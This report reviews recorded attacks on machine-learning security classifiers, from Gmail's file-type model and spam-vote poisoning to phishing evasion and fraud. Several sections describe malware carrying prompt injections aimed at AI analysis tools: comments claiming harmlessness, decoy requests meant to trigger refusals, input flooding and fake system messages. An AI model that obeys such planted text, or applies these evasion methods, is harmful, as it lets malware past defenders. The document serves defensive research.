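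Nasr and colleagues, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, studied Magika, a neural network that helps Gmail identify the file types of attachments. Running the most advanced malware detectors on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail first checks for signs of known malware. Magika and older tools then identify the file's type and route it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. Malware that reaches the wrong scanner is more likely to get through. Magika examined only 1,536 bytes of each file. The open-source version had the same parameters as the one in Gmail, which made a white-box attack possible.

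The researchers tested Magika on 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types it recognised. When they ignored whether the altered files still worked, changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of them. For seven common formats, they then changed only bytes that could vary without breaking the file. They needed 13 bytes to reach 90%, and with no limit on the number of bytes they reached 100%.

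These percentages measure how often files were misidentified, not how often malware was delivered. Nasr and colleagues report one proof of concept for the whole pipeline. With Gmail's permission, they sent a malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and it arrived. The file also had to get past checks other than Magika, and whether it would open normally depended on the recipient's operating system. This test shows that a malicious file could be delivered, but not how often the attack would have worked.

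The researchers then tested defences. Keeping a retrained version of the model private reduced the attack's success rate at ten changed bytes from about 90% to 35% when the attacker trained one substitute model to practise on. Attackers who trained many substitutes recovered most of that loss. The researchers also tried training the model on altered files, but this lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and to below 90% when the training covered larger changes.

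Google's deployed defence scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before the model processes them, which adds less than a microsecond per file. Even an attacker who trained 512 substitute models with different keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues note that the defence can still fail against someone who obtains the key and the model, or who can make very many queries.

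The attacker who needed 13 bytes for 90% had the production model, and the one who needed 50 bytes for 20% did not, so part of the improvement comes from keeping the new model private. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a defence against model extraction works well under one threat model but fails under another because of one token added to the prompt.

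### From a weakness to an attack

The Gmail study shows that a real product had a weakness. Google didn't need evidence that criminals were exploiting it, because the fix took few resources to run and the damage could have been serious. Most of the 88 papers show only that a model built by researchers makes errors under conditions the researchers chose. An operator whose system meets those conditions should assume it has the same weakness.

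Generous assumptions about the attacker make sense for testing a defence, because a defence that holds against an attacker who knows everything will also hold against one who knows less. The same reasoning doesn't apply to attacks, since one that succeeds with full knowledge may fail without it. Eykholt and colleagues argue that reviewers have confused the two, demanding near-perfect defences while accepting attacks that few people could carry out.

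Even when an attack is practical, attackers may have other ways to get the same result. Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a 2022 Twitter exchange in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why he should prioritise adversarial examples when many more common attacks already got past detection. He argued that computing the change is much easier than building a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable pattern, and he bet that Sophos could block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale. Battista Biggio, a prominent researcher in the field, replied that the work still makes attacks harder and reveals when a model has not learned what its makers expected. Both can be right, because Berlin was thinking of mass campaigns, while many papers describe an attacker who needs to get through only once.

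An attack's success rate is not enough to determine whether criminals would use it, because that also depends on how difficult the alternatives are. Nasr and colleagues believe the research technique was the easier option against Gmail, since disguising malware from a specialised scanner is laborious. If they are right, criminals had a reason to use it while the public model was in production. The study doesn't report any criminal doing so, but it also doesn't describe a search of Gmail's records for such attacks.

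## Attacks recorded against deployed classifiers

Spammers have attacked Gmail's spam filter for years by simpler means than exploiting the weakness in Gmail's file-type model, which criminals may or may not have found. Public accounts of attacks on classifiers usually show either that someone tried to deceive a classifier or that it gave wrong answers, but not that a deliberate attempt caused the errors. Even fewer accounts include a figure for the harm than show both intent and success.

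### Fake votes for spam

Webmail services let users correct the spam filter by marking a message as "not spam". The filter learns from these votes, so someone who controls enough mailboxes can poison it.

According to Virus Bulletin (2010), a security publication, Microsoft sued the Connecticut spammer Boris Mizhen and several firms he controlled, accusing them of using phony Hotmail accounts to mark their unwanted email as "not spam". An associate of Mizhen's replied that the messages weren't spam, because many users had moved them out of their junk folders. If Microsoft was right, many of those users were the phony accounts. Mizhen had earlier agreed to pay Microsoft $2 million to settle a 2003 lawsuit over spam to Hotmail users, and had promised to stop sending it. A lawsuit gives only one side's version, but Microsoft ran the mailboxes and was well placed to know which accounts had marked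 the messages.

A year later, *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) described the same attack on a larger scale. Spammers used bots to send spam from large collections of hijacked webmail accounts and to vote "not spam" on spam that arrived in those accounts' inboxes. The votes led filters to treat the messages as legitimate, so the spammers' addresses could send for longer.

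A single such vote looks harmless because honest users also move messages out of the junk folder. Ramachandran and colleagues studied four months of voting records from a large webmail provider and explained why existing detection methods could not find the attack in them. Their own method identified the compromised accounts by clustering, which means grouping similar items. These records are the best evidence of poisoning among the cases here, because they come from a working system and cover many attackers instead of one defendant.

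Gmail's spam filter faced the same kind of attack. Bursztein (2018), Google's head of anti-abuse research, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them changed how the filter classified mail. Google had good reason to detect such attacks and little reason to publicise one that succeeded, so the count of attempts is more reliable evidence than the absence of reported successes.

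Bursztein also describes an evasion attack from a few years earlier. A spammer noticed that when an email contained the same multipart attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer added an invisible first part full of reputable web domains, hoping that the filter would count them in the message's favour. This old trick, called keyword stuffing, required knowing how Gmail displays mail but not how its model worked. Bursztein doesn't say how many messages got through or how Google noticed.

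Attackers can also use feedback to get innocent people blocked. Bursztein reproduces a black-market post advertising a way to "use Google" to take out a competitor. The post suggests that somebody thought there was a market for the service, but it doesn't show that the service worked.

### Mutant ransomware on VirusTotal

Antivirus companies learn from each other's samples and verdicts, in part through VirusTotal. Someone once uploaded a large batch of strange files there, an incident researchers often cite as poisoning.

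McAfee's threat research team noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family, with many samples arriving within a short time. The samples contained the same strings of text, their code was 74% to 98% alike, and they all had the same compile time, which is when source code is turned into a working program. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the researchers concluded that someone had run an original file through "metame", a tool that rewrites a program's code so that each copy looks different. Some of the mutants would not run, but several antivirus vendors still classified them as part of the ransomware family.

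The products labelled broken files as ransomware, and there is no record of any harm. For a poisoning attack to succeed, a vendor would also have had to train a model on the mutants, and the model would then have had to make errors on other files. Neither step appears in the account of this case, but the route is plausible. Joyce and colleagues took the labels for their malware dataset from VirusTotal scans, as many researchers do, and a batch of mislabelled files could enter training data the same way.

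Nobody knows who uploaded the files, or why. Sabotage, a criminal's failed attempts to produce new variants, and a student's experiments with metame would all have left the same traces. The original write-up names a McAfee researcher as its source and cites no published report. The specialists' observation is credible, but other people can't check their interpretation of it.

### Fraud against face recognition

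AVID took the VirusTotal case from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. It also includes two frauds against face-recognition identity checks, and these involved much more money.

In 2018, two people in Shanghai began impersonating others to the local government's tax system. They bought photographs and identity details, turned the photographs into video, and used modified phones to feed the video to the system in place of a live camera image. The system's face recognition accepted the video as the real person. The pair then issued fake invoices through a shell company, in a scheme worth about $77 million. Chinese prosecutors and the press made the case public, so the fraud is well attested, but it is much less clear how the face-recognition system scored the videos or how many it rejected.

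The other fraud took place in California, where a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims from October 2020 to December 2021 and received at least $3.4 million. The company ID.me checked claimants' identities by comparing a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. The man obtained fake driving licences that carried other people's details and pictures of himself in various wigs, and he wore the matching wig for each selfie.

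Federal prosecutors brought charges, so the evidence of intent and harm is unusually good. It is less clear that he fooled a classifier. The forged licence deceived the identity check, but the face model correctly matched two pictures of the same man. The Shanghai videos also showed the right person's face, so the weak point there was probably the test for a live camera image, not the face comparison. An operator who logged only match scores would have found nothing wrong in either case.

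### Researchers' tests in the same lists

Catalogues of attacks on AI also include tests by researchers, which are easy to mistake for crimes. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the MITRE catalogue, labels *VirusTotal Poisoning* an "incident" and lists the attacker as unknown. Another entry, in much the same format, describes a test by researchers who altered malware to get past an antimalware model. They built a stand-in for the model, used gradients to alter malicious files until the stand-in passed them, and found that most of the files then got past the real model too. The entry also mentions what an adversary could do "in practice".

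The catalogue has included other tests since its early days. In one, MITRE's staff carried out a physical attack on a face identification system. In another, Microsoft's staff carried out an evasion attack on one of the company's systems. Both belong with the demonstrations in the previous section. Counting all the catalogue's case studies as recorded attacks therefore gives too high a number. Even the "incident" label can cover a case like the VirusTotal uploads, where nobody has established that there was an attack.

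### Nine thousand uncertain pages

Apruzzese and colleagues investigated whether real attackers use the gradient methods common in the research literature. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradient computations. They then asked a well-known security company for data from its phishing detector, a deep-learning system in daily use.

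The detector judged web pages by how they looked. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) describe such a system step by step in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* It belonged to a large security company that they call Sigma, which may well be the same company as in the other study, since the two studies share three authors. Sigma's system compares a page with stored images of the real websites of brands that phishers often imitate. If the page is identical to a brand's real site, the system treats it as benign. Otherwise, it finds the brand that the page most resembles and calculates a confidence that the page is an imitation.

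The system treats a page as phishing if its result is above an upper threshold. If the result is below a lower threshold, the system treats the page as unrelated to any brand on its list and lets it through. Pages in between go into a queue for security staff to review. These pages stay visible to users until staff decide, because the company would rather miss some phishing than block legitimate sites. Staff also use the queued pages to improve the detector.

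In July 2022, the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, or about 290 a day, which experts had to sort by hand. The researchers then examined the phishing pages among them to work out what had caused the uncertain results.

The vast majority were "out of distribution", meaning unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. For example, a detector trained only on a bank's old login page may fail when a phisher copies the new one, even if the phisher doesn't know the detector exists.

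The researchers looked more closely at a small subset of the remaining pages. Apruzzese and colleagues later published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The phishers had blurred or stretched logos, added patterns to the background, or written the company's name in a different style. These techniques are decades old, but they still kept a modern neural network from confidently classifying the pages.

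The researchers took the 100 pages, about 1% of the 9,000, from the minority that resembled the training data, so the sample is weak evidence of how many of the 9,000 were deliberate attempts at evasion. Intent is hard to establish even for a single page. A phisher may have blurred a logo to confuse a detector, or may have copied a small image and enlarged it.

Later papers describe the case in stronger terms. Draganovic and colleagues mention over 9,000 "evasions" in a month, and Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, call them false negatives. If the detector worked like Sigma's, calling them false negatives is fair in one sense, because the detector didn't block the pages and users could have visited them. But it had marked the pages as doubtful, and that is the only reason anyone looked at them.

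#### What the queue could not catch

Apruzzese and colleagues found no evidence of gradient-based attacks among the pages, but they say that attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

The way the pages were selected is a further reason for caution. An attacker who uses gradients tries to push the score as far as possible in the desired direction. If the attack works, the detector scores the page as harmless with high confidence, and the page never enters the queue of doubtful pages. In the 2021 phishing contest, for example, contestants had to get their pages below a score of 0.1, which is probably far from any range of uncertain scores. The queue therefore tends to miss the most effective attacks and collect clumsy ones. To find the effective ones, the company would also have had to check a sample of the pages its detector had passed with high confidence.

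The July 2022 data shows that phishers can cause problems for a commercial detector without using mathematics, but not whether a few of them do better with it.

#### Did the pages fool people?

A phishing page does harm only if someone types a password into it. Nobody has reported how many people fell for the 9,000 pages, but two experiments give some idea of how convincing such pages are.

Draganovic and colleagues obtained hundreds of Sigma's doubtful pages from late 2022, all of which the company's analysts had confirmed were phishing. Most were poorly made. The researchers showed a 126-person sample some well-made pages and some poorly made ones, without mentioning phishing. A few of the well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised other pages as fake.

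Yuan and colleagues picked 28 of the 100 pages in the July 2022 set, which imitated eight well-known brands. Each of 235 participants judged four of these, along with seven legitimate pages and four phishing pages that the researchers had altered. Another 235 people judged ordinary phishing pages, with no changes made to evade a detector. Participants recognised the real evasive pages as phishing more often than the ordinary ones.

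The changes that confused the detector may therefore also have put off some victims, since a blurred logo looks odd to people too. But Yuan and colleagues told their participants to expect phishing, which makes people more watchful than usual, and the ordinary pages came from an older dataset and may have differed in other ways. Of the four alterations that the researchers made themselves, only added typing errors clearly gave the page away. The other three, such as adding a background image, deceived people about as well as unaltered phishing did, so a careful phisher can apparently get past a detector without putting off the victim.

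#### The same tricks on a larger scale

A later study suggests that the July 2022 pages were not peculiar to one company. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran seven detectors on 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands, collected from phishing addresses reported between July 2021 and July 2023. The detectors did notably worse than they had on the tidier datasets in their original papers.

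Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 of the failures by hand. Some pages had no logo, so a logo-based detector had nothing to compare. On others, the phisher had changed the logo's colour. One page showed the Facebook name in capitals and a different typeface, while the real site uses lower case. Some detectors also failed because companies had redesigned their logos or websites since the reference images were made, which is consistent with the "natural" changes at the security company.

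Real phishers made all these pages, but the detectors were research models that Ji and colleagues had retrained. The phishers can't have tested their pages against those models. Some may have been trying to evade a commercial product, and others may have made their design choices for reasons unrelated to evasion.

Phishers can also keep a classifier from seeing the phishing page. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every layer of security at five companies over ten months. They had to build their own analysis system to get around cloaking, in which a website shows a harmless page to any visitor that looks like an automated scanner. A classifier can therefore score the page it receives correctly and still miss the attack. The companies learned of these messages only because recipients recognised them as phishing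 and reported them, so the collection would not include messages that deceived their recipients.

### Malware with text for AI analysts

In 2022, phishers had to get past models that compare images. Since then, security companies have added language models that read the text inside a suspicious file and classify it or help an analyst understand the code. Malware authors have responded with prompt injection, adding sentences to their files that don't affect what the malware does and are meant only for a language model to read.

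The largest collection of such malware comes from Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 samples from four malware families, collected from January 2025 to July 2026. Talos looks for these samples by filtering for language addressed to AI tools.

The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. It begins with a comment telling AI tools that the script is harmless and describing a function it doesn't have. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the identical comment in nine other scripts by at least four actors. Fetterman writes that none of these were versions of FRUITSHELL. The actors had copied the comment into their own malware, some of it much more advanced.

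The origin of FRUITSHELL weakens the case a little. Google's threat intelligence group reported that real attackers used it, but Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes it as a script for penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, so its author may have meant it for authorised tests. The nine copies are better evidence that criminals took up the idea, though copying a comment takes little effort and doesn't show that the copier had seen it work.

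Talos tested whether such text works, and the most successful techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That is a large effect for a few lines of text. But because the figure covers only those techniques in Talos's own tests, it doesn't show how often such text has let malware past a security product in use.

Unlike a blurred logo, a prompt injection contains text that defenders can always search for because, as Fetterman points out, it has to be in plain language for the model to read it. If that text tells an AI tool to ignore a file, defenders have a good reason to examine the file.

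#### GuardBreaker

*GuardBreaker*, published by the Slovak security company ESET in September 2026, reports that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used a variation on the idea in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The attack used a script designed to download and install MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that brings in further malware.

A comment in the script contained a decoy request for dangerous information that language models are trained to refuse. ESET believes that the group wanted an AI scanner to refuse the request and stop reading before it reached the malicious code. A scanner that treats a refusal as a warning would flag the script instead. In other recent attacks, the group also tried to evade analysis by checking whether the victim's computer was running well-known analysis tools.

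There is very strong evidence that the attacker meant to mislead an AI system, because the comment has no other purpose, the attack had a real target, and the loader links the attack to a particular group. ESET calls it an attempt and infers that UAC-0099 expected the target's defences to include an AI system, but this does not establish that they did.

ESET lists similar attempts in software packages that criminals upload to public repositories, hoping programmers will install them. In one package, the attackers told any AI model reading the code to report it as clean. Another package's main file contained tens of thousands of repetitions of a single phrase, apparently so that a model would reach its limit on input text before it reached the malware. Security companies found these packages, so at least some scanners or analysts were not deceived.

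#### A macOS backdoor

The most elaborate example is macOS.Gaslight, a program that steals passwords and browser data from Apple computers and lets an operator run commands on them. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) reports that the program contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired credentials, full disks and memory failures. The messages imitate the format that an AI analysis tool might use for its own. According to SentinelLABS, they were meant to make the tool treat its session as unreliable and abandon the analysis.

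SentinelLABS, the research team at the security company SentinelOne, attributes the malware with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The attribution is based largely on Apple's detection rules, which place the file in a family that SentinelLABS already associated with that country. SentinelLABS doesn't name a victim. The researchers had only the file, not the settings an operator would supply when running it.

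Someone uploaded the file to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026. SentinelLABS noticed it in early June because of an update to XProtect, the malware scanner built into macOS. The scanning engines on VirusTotal still didn't detect it on 23 June. These were static engines, which examine a file without running it, and nothing suggests that they used a language model that could read the fake messages, so their failure to detect the file isn't evidence that the messages worked. The engines may have missed it simply because it was new. Vendors later began to detect the malware, and Moonlock's *New Gaslight malware uses prompt injection to evade AI analysis* shows a sample that 29 vendors detected.

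SentinelLABS does not report testing the Gaslight malware's prompt-injection messages on an AI tool, or any case in which they misled one. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), nevertheless describes the malware as causing AI tools to misread the file or stop their analysis, "enabling data theft and system compromise". Someone who relied on the database would count a deceived classifier and a resulting theft, though SentinelLABS's primary account supports neither.

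### Cheap methods and kept evidence

None of these attackers is known to have needed a gradient or a copy of the target model. They used fake accounts, wigs, stretched logos and comments in code. The modified phones in Shanghai were probably the most technical preparation, and even there the attackers bypassed the face model instead of calculating an input it would misclassify.

Methods that take little effort also spread easily. Attackers used "not spam" votes at Hotmail, at the provider that Ramachandran and colleagues studied, and at Gmail. At least four actors reused the same comment about a harmless script. People who can't devise an evasion can buy one. In 2018, Bursztein described underground services that tested a malicious file against all the antivirus products or disguised it until none of them detected it, and some of these services offered a warranty. Customers don't need to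 know whether the products use machine learning.

Most of the attacks came to light because someone had kept the material and somebody else went back to it:

| What the attackers did | What someone had kept | Who examined it |
|---|---|---|
| Voted "not spam" from hijacked accounts | Four months of votes | Ramachandran and colleagues |
| Uploaded mutant ransomware | Files on VirusTotal | McAfee |
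| Altered the look of phishing pages | Pages with uncertain scores | The detector's staff, then Apruzzese and colleagues |
| Sent phishing emails that passed every filter | Messages reported by recipients | Boulila and colleagues |
| Reused a comment aimed at AI tools | Scripts collected over 15 months | Fetterman |
| Added fake system messages to a macOS backdoor | A file on VirusTotal | SentinelLABS |

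In several of these cases, the material was useful only when investigators could examine many items together. An investigator would have learned almost nothing from a single "not spam" vote or mutant file. The copied comment became evidence of reuse once Talos could compare scripts from different actors, months apart.

Unlike the other recorded attacks, the face-recognition frauds became public through criminal cases, after the money was gone. They also have the clearest figures for harm, because prosecutors have to establish who committed the fraud and how much money was lost. Security researchers usually have a file or a web page and no access to the victim, so they can describe a method in detail without knowing whether it ever worked.

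## What a short incident record means for the threat model

An operator deciding how much to spend on protecting a classifier needs some idea of how often people attack such systems, but few clear cases are on record. Attackers may seldom target models because easier methods work, and if so, the operator can spend the money elsewhere. Or they may target models often without anyone noticing, in which case someone may already be evading the operator's classifier.

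### What the incident databases count

How long the incident record looks depends on the collection. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine public collections, with counts updated to July 2026. The largest has more than 16,600 entries. One of the smallest has 32 AI security incidents, which Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) assembled in *When Your AI Becomes a Target* from earlier reports and new ones they gathered.

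| Collection | Entries | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | More than 16,600 | Harms and hazards of all kinds involving AI |
| Huntr | More than 2,300 | Security flaws that users submit |
| AVID | More than 1,500 | Ethical and security problems |
| AI Incident Database | More than 1,500 | Ethical and security problems |
| Grosse and colleagues | 32 | AI security incidents |
| MITRE ATLAS | 31 case studies | Attacks and researchers' tests |

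The OECD's total depends partly on how much the press writes about AI. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes the monitor as mostly automated and says it added about 330 reports a month in 2025. The count for MITRE ATLAS is also uncertain. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, puts it at 57 case studies, but this figure and the other count may come from different dates. A few dozen case studies, some of them researchers' tests, can't show how often attacks happen.

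Most entries in the large collections don't describe an attack on a model. A hiring model that unfairly rejects women does real harm, but there is no attacker, as Bieringer and colleagues point out about ethical incidents. A flaw listed on Huntr may never have been used against anyone.

Software labels entries in the AI Incident Database by type of risk. Five categories hold 948 entries: 283 concern malicious actors and misuse, 261 failures and limitations of AI systems, 219 discrimination and toxic content, 109 misinformation, and only 76 (8%) privacy and security. The privacy and security category also includes leaks of personal data.

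Incidents labeled "malicious actors" mostly involve people using AI against somebody else rather than attacking an AI system. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies entries from the same database, reports that most such incidents in the past three years were fraud, scams or targeted attacks, and very few were cyberattacks. It also tags 51% of all incidents as intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is generating deepfake videos. A criminal who fakes a video of a company director to obtain a payment acts intentionally, but the AI system is working as the criminal wants.

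Bieringer and colleagues also note that most of the databases rely on news articles rather than reports from the organisations involved. If an operator keeps an attack quiet, it enters the record only when a journalist, a researcher or a court discovers it. Even then, according to Grosse and colleagues, published accounts leave out too much about the company and its AI system for anyone to study the attacker's motives properly.

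### From attacks to public reports

An attack usually reaches the public record only if the operator notices it and then discloses it. Let N be the number of attacks, d the chance that an operator notices an attack, and s the chance that it discloses one it has noticed. Then

expected public reports = N × d × s

Suppose that there are 200 attacks in a year, that operators notice 5% of them, and that they disclose a tenth of those. The expected number of reports is 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1. Each attack has a 0.995 chance of staying out of the record, so the chance that all 200 stay out is

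0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

Nobody has measured the 5% or the tenth, and the true values could be much higher or lower. But the example shows that an empty record is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that 200 attacks and no attacks are equally likely. An empty record is certain if there were no attacks and has a 37% chance if there were 200. Seeing an empty record therefore lowers the probability of 200 attacks from 50% to 0.37 / 1.37, or 27%.

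Better monitoring would make an empty incident record much stronger evidence that attacks are rare. If operators noticed half of all attacks and disclosed half of those, there would be only a 0.3% chance that even 20 attacks would all go unrecorded.

The calculation assumes that operators notice each attack independently, but attacks come in campaigns. Suppose that the 200 attacks are ten campaigns of 20, and that an operator either notices and discloses a whole campaign or misses it all. With the same chances as before, the expected number of disclosed attacks is still one, but the record stays empty in 95% of years. In the other years, 20 attacks appear at once and look like a wave.

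Some attacks are also much easier to notice than others, so an operator who ranks threats by counting public cases could easily get the order backwards. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 quiet evasions, each with a 0.5% chance of becoming public, and 20 large frauds, each with a 50% chance. On average, the record would contain five evasions and ten frauds, although evasions were 50 times as common. The face-recognition frauds left missing money that could be traced, but a malicious attachment that nobody opens causes no such loss.

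Operators also have reasons not to report what they notice. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, warn that companies worried about exposing their intellectual property may under-report. Their example, the difficulty of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, is an analogy and does not measure what AI companies do. Outsiders partly make up for under-reporting. Cisco Talos, for instance, could publish its malware samples with prompt injections without asking any victim.

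### What practitioners say they have noticed

An anonymous survey avoids part of the disclosure problem, because respondents can describe an attack without naming their employer. In 2022, Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether they had encountered a circumvention of their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said they had, and eight of those had seen more than four. These figures make attacks look fairly common.

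Attacks on machine learning look much rarer in the respondents' descriptions. Only five respondents described one. Six described data breaches, four described other security problems such as botnets and stolen computing power, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

Even the five reports are mixed. Two concerned image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. One concerned job seekers who spammed a system to improve their chances. For another, the only detail given was that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The most detailed report described poisoning by people with legitimate access to the data: workers at a partner company who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation, and stalled or sabotaged the work. None of the five described an outsider getting malware, spam or fraud past a security classifier.

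One respondent did describe something close to that, but in answer to a different question, so it isn't among the five. Users were posting different comments to learn what set off the company's spam and abuse models, then sharing the results to help others get past them. This is black-box evasion at an early stage, against the kind of classifier this report covers. A survey can also lead to overcounting. Another respondent described "something kind of like a poisoning attack", in which too many samples from one malware family had made a new model worse than the old one, but the cause was a badly configured filter.

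A record of the attacks people noticed doesn't show how many they missed. In their 2023 survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues asked how likely respondents were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers averaged about 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75, much as random numbers would be. The researchers judged the answers unusable. Perhaps the question was unclear, but most practitioners would also have no basis for an answer, since they would need to know about attacks they had missed.

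This uncertainty supports the view of Mink and colleagues that public reports may understate the number of attacks. Their reasons, both sound, are that the attacks are hard to detect and that calls for auditing models are fairly recent.

Their other evidence is weaker. They cite researchers who evaded, poisoned or copied production systems, but this shows only that the systems were vulnerable, not how many criminals tried to attack them. They also list the mutant ransomware on VirusTotal as poisoning by real attackers, though nobody has established who uploaded it or why. The public record almost certainly understates attacks, but nobody knows whether the true number is twice the recorded one or 200 times as large.

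Grosse and colleagues suggest in the 2023 survey that companies' limits on outsiders' access may also help explain the short record, though they explain little of it for spam filters and malware scanners.

### The case against paying for robust models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), are more willing to accept the short record as a sign that attacks are rare. They argue that most organisations have no immediate need for a robust model, one that an adversary can't easily fool. Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. Attackers also often have easier options than fooling the model. Someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis can alter the medical record instead of the scan, and a malware author can disguise a file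 with a cheap packing tool.

Raff and colleagues test the argument on eight well-known cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS. One is an experiment in which researchers copied a machine-translation model by querying it. The experiment covered one pair of languages, while a commercial service supports over 100 languages. Raff and colleagues calculate that a thief would have to repeat the attack more than 5,000 times, and might as well build a translation system from scratch. The calculation doesn't apply to a thief who wants only one pair, such as English and German. Another case is a printed patch that, worn on a hat, stops face recognition from identifying the wearer. Raff and colleagues point out that the patch may attract more attention than the wearer's face would have.

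Raff and colleagues are less convincing on the Proofpoint spam filter, which researchers beat using a copied model. They conclude that no particular remedy was necessary because other parts of the detection system still worked, but their source for this is Proofpoint's own response to the discovery.

The argument also depends on what the paper counts as an attack. It excludes cases from MITRE ATLAS in which people relied on human effort alone, which makes sense in a paper about automated attacks on models. But the recorded attackers used fake votes, wigs and blurred logos, and an operator has to deal with those too. The paper also puts the probability of poisoning at roughly zero for an average company, but a webmail provider whose filter learns from users' votes is more exposed, as the "not spam" campaigns against Hotmail and Gmail show.

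Raff and colleagues make important exceptions for organisations that offer attackers a large reward, supply models to other companies, or belong to or serve a government, and recommend that these organisations take robustness seriously. They also make an exception for products that an attacker can take apart at home. Researchers reverse-engineered one such product, the antivirus Cylance, and found strings of text that made its model treat malicious files as harmless. Raff and colleagues describe robust machine learning as one of the only workable defences there. These exceptions cover banks, antivirus companies and many suppliers of email security, so the paper's title applies much less to security classifiers than to models used in business generally.

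#### How much accuracy is robustness worth?

Raff and colleagues put the trade-off in a formula. The ordinary model has accuracy A, and the robust one has accuracy A − z, so z is the accuracy that robustness costs. A share p of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n and an adversarial error costs c_a. In their first equation, every attack beats the ordinary model, while the robust model is wrong about attacks as often as it is about everything else. Leaving out training costs, the two models are equally expensive when

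c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z)

Each side adds the cost of ordinary errors to the cost of successful attacks. Subtracting the terms that both sides share leaves

c_a·p(A − z) = c_n(1 − p)z

On the left is what the robust model saves by stopping attacks, and on the right is what it loses through extra errors on ordinary inputs. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

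z = c_a·p·A / (c_n(1 − p) + c_a·p)

(The simplified equation printed in the paper drops a z from one term, so it's safer to start from the first equation.)

With A = 0.95, p = 0.01 and equal costs, z is 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points, so a robust model would have to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. If an adversarial error costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, z rises to 0.95 / 1.99, or about 48 points, and a robust model that is wrong more than half the time would still break even. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. For example, a borrower who receives a loan by mistake may repay it, while a fraudster moves the money where the lender can't recover it.

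The formula can also be turned round to show how common attacks must be before a given loss is worth accepting. When Nasr and colleagues trained Gmail's file-type model on altered files, its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97%. For a security classifier with the same two-point loss, the break-even points would be:

| Cost of an adversarial error, compared with an ordinary one | Share of inputs that must be attacks |
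|---|---|
| The same | 1 in 50 |
| 100 times as much | 1 in 4,900 |
| 10,000 times as much | 1 in 485,000 |

In the hypothetical mail service, where one attachment in 100,000 is an attack, the robust model would pay for itself only if an adversarial error cost about 2,060 times as much as an ordinary one. If wrongly blocking an invoice wastes $5 of somebody's time, the average successful attack would have to cost about $10,300. Ransomware can cost far more, but many malicious attachments do no damage because nobody opens them.

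#### What the formula assumes

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every attack beats the ordinary model. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. If a third of attacks beat the ordinary model, the tolerable loss in the equal-cost example falls from 0.95 points to about 0.28.

The paper's text and equation are also inconsistent about the robust model. In the text, all attacks on it fail, but in the equation, some succeed. If all attacks failed, the tolerable loss would be c_a·p / (c_n(1 − p)). That is about 1.01 points with equal costs, and more than the model's entire accuracy when an adversarial error costs 100 times as much. Both versions probably make robust models look better than they are, because in practice these models tend to make more errors on attacks than on ordinary inputs.

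For a security classifier, the bigger problem may be that the formula weights all ordinary errors equally. Much of the malware that a scanner misses was never designed to fool it but is just as harmful. If the robust model loses its two points by blocking more harmless files, the loss is an inconvenience, but if it misses more ordinary malware instead, it may do more harm than it prevents.

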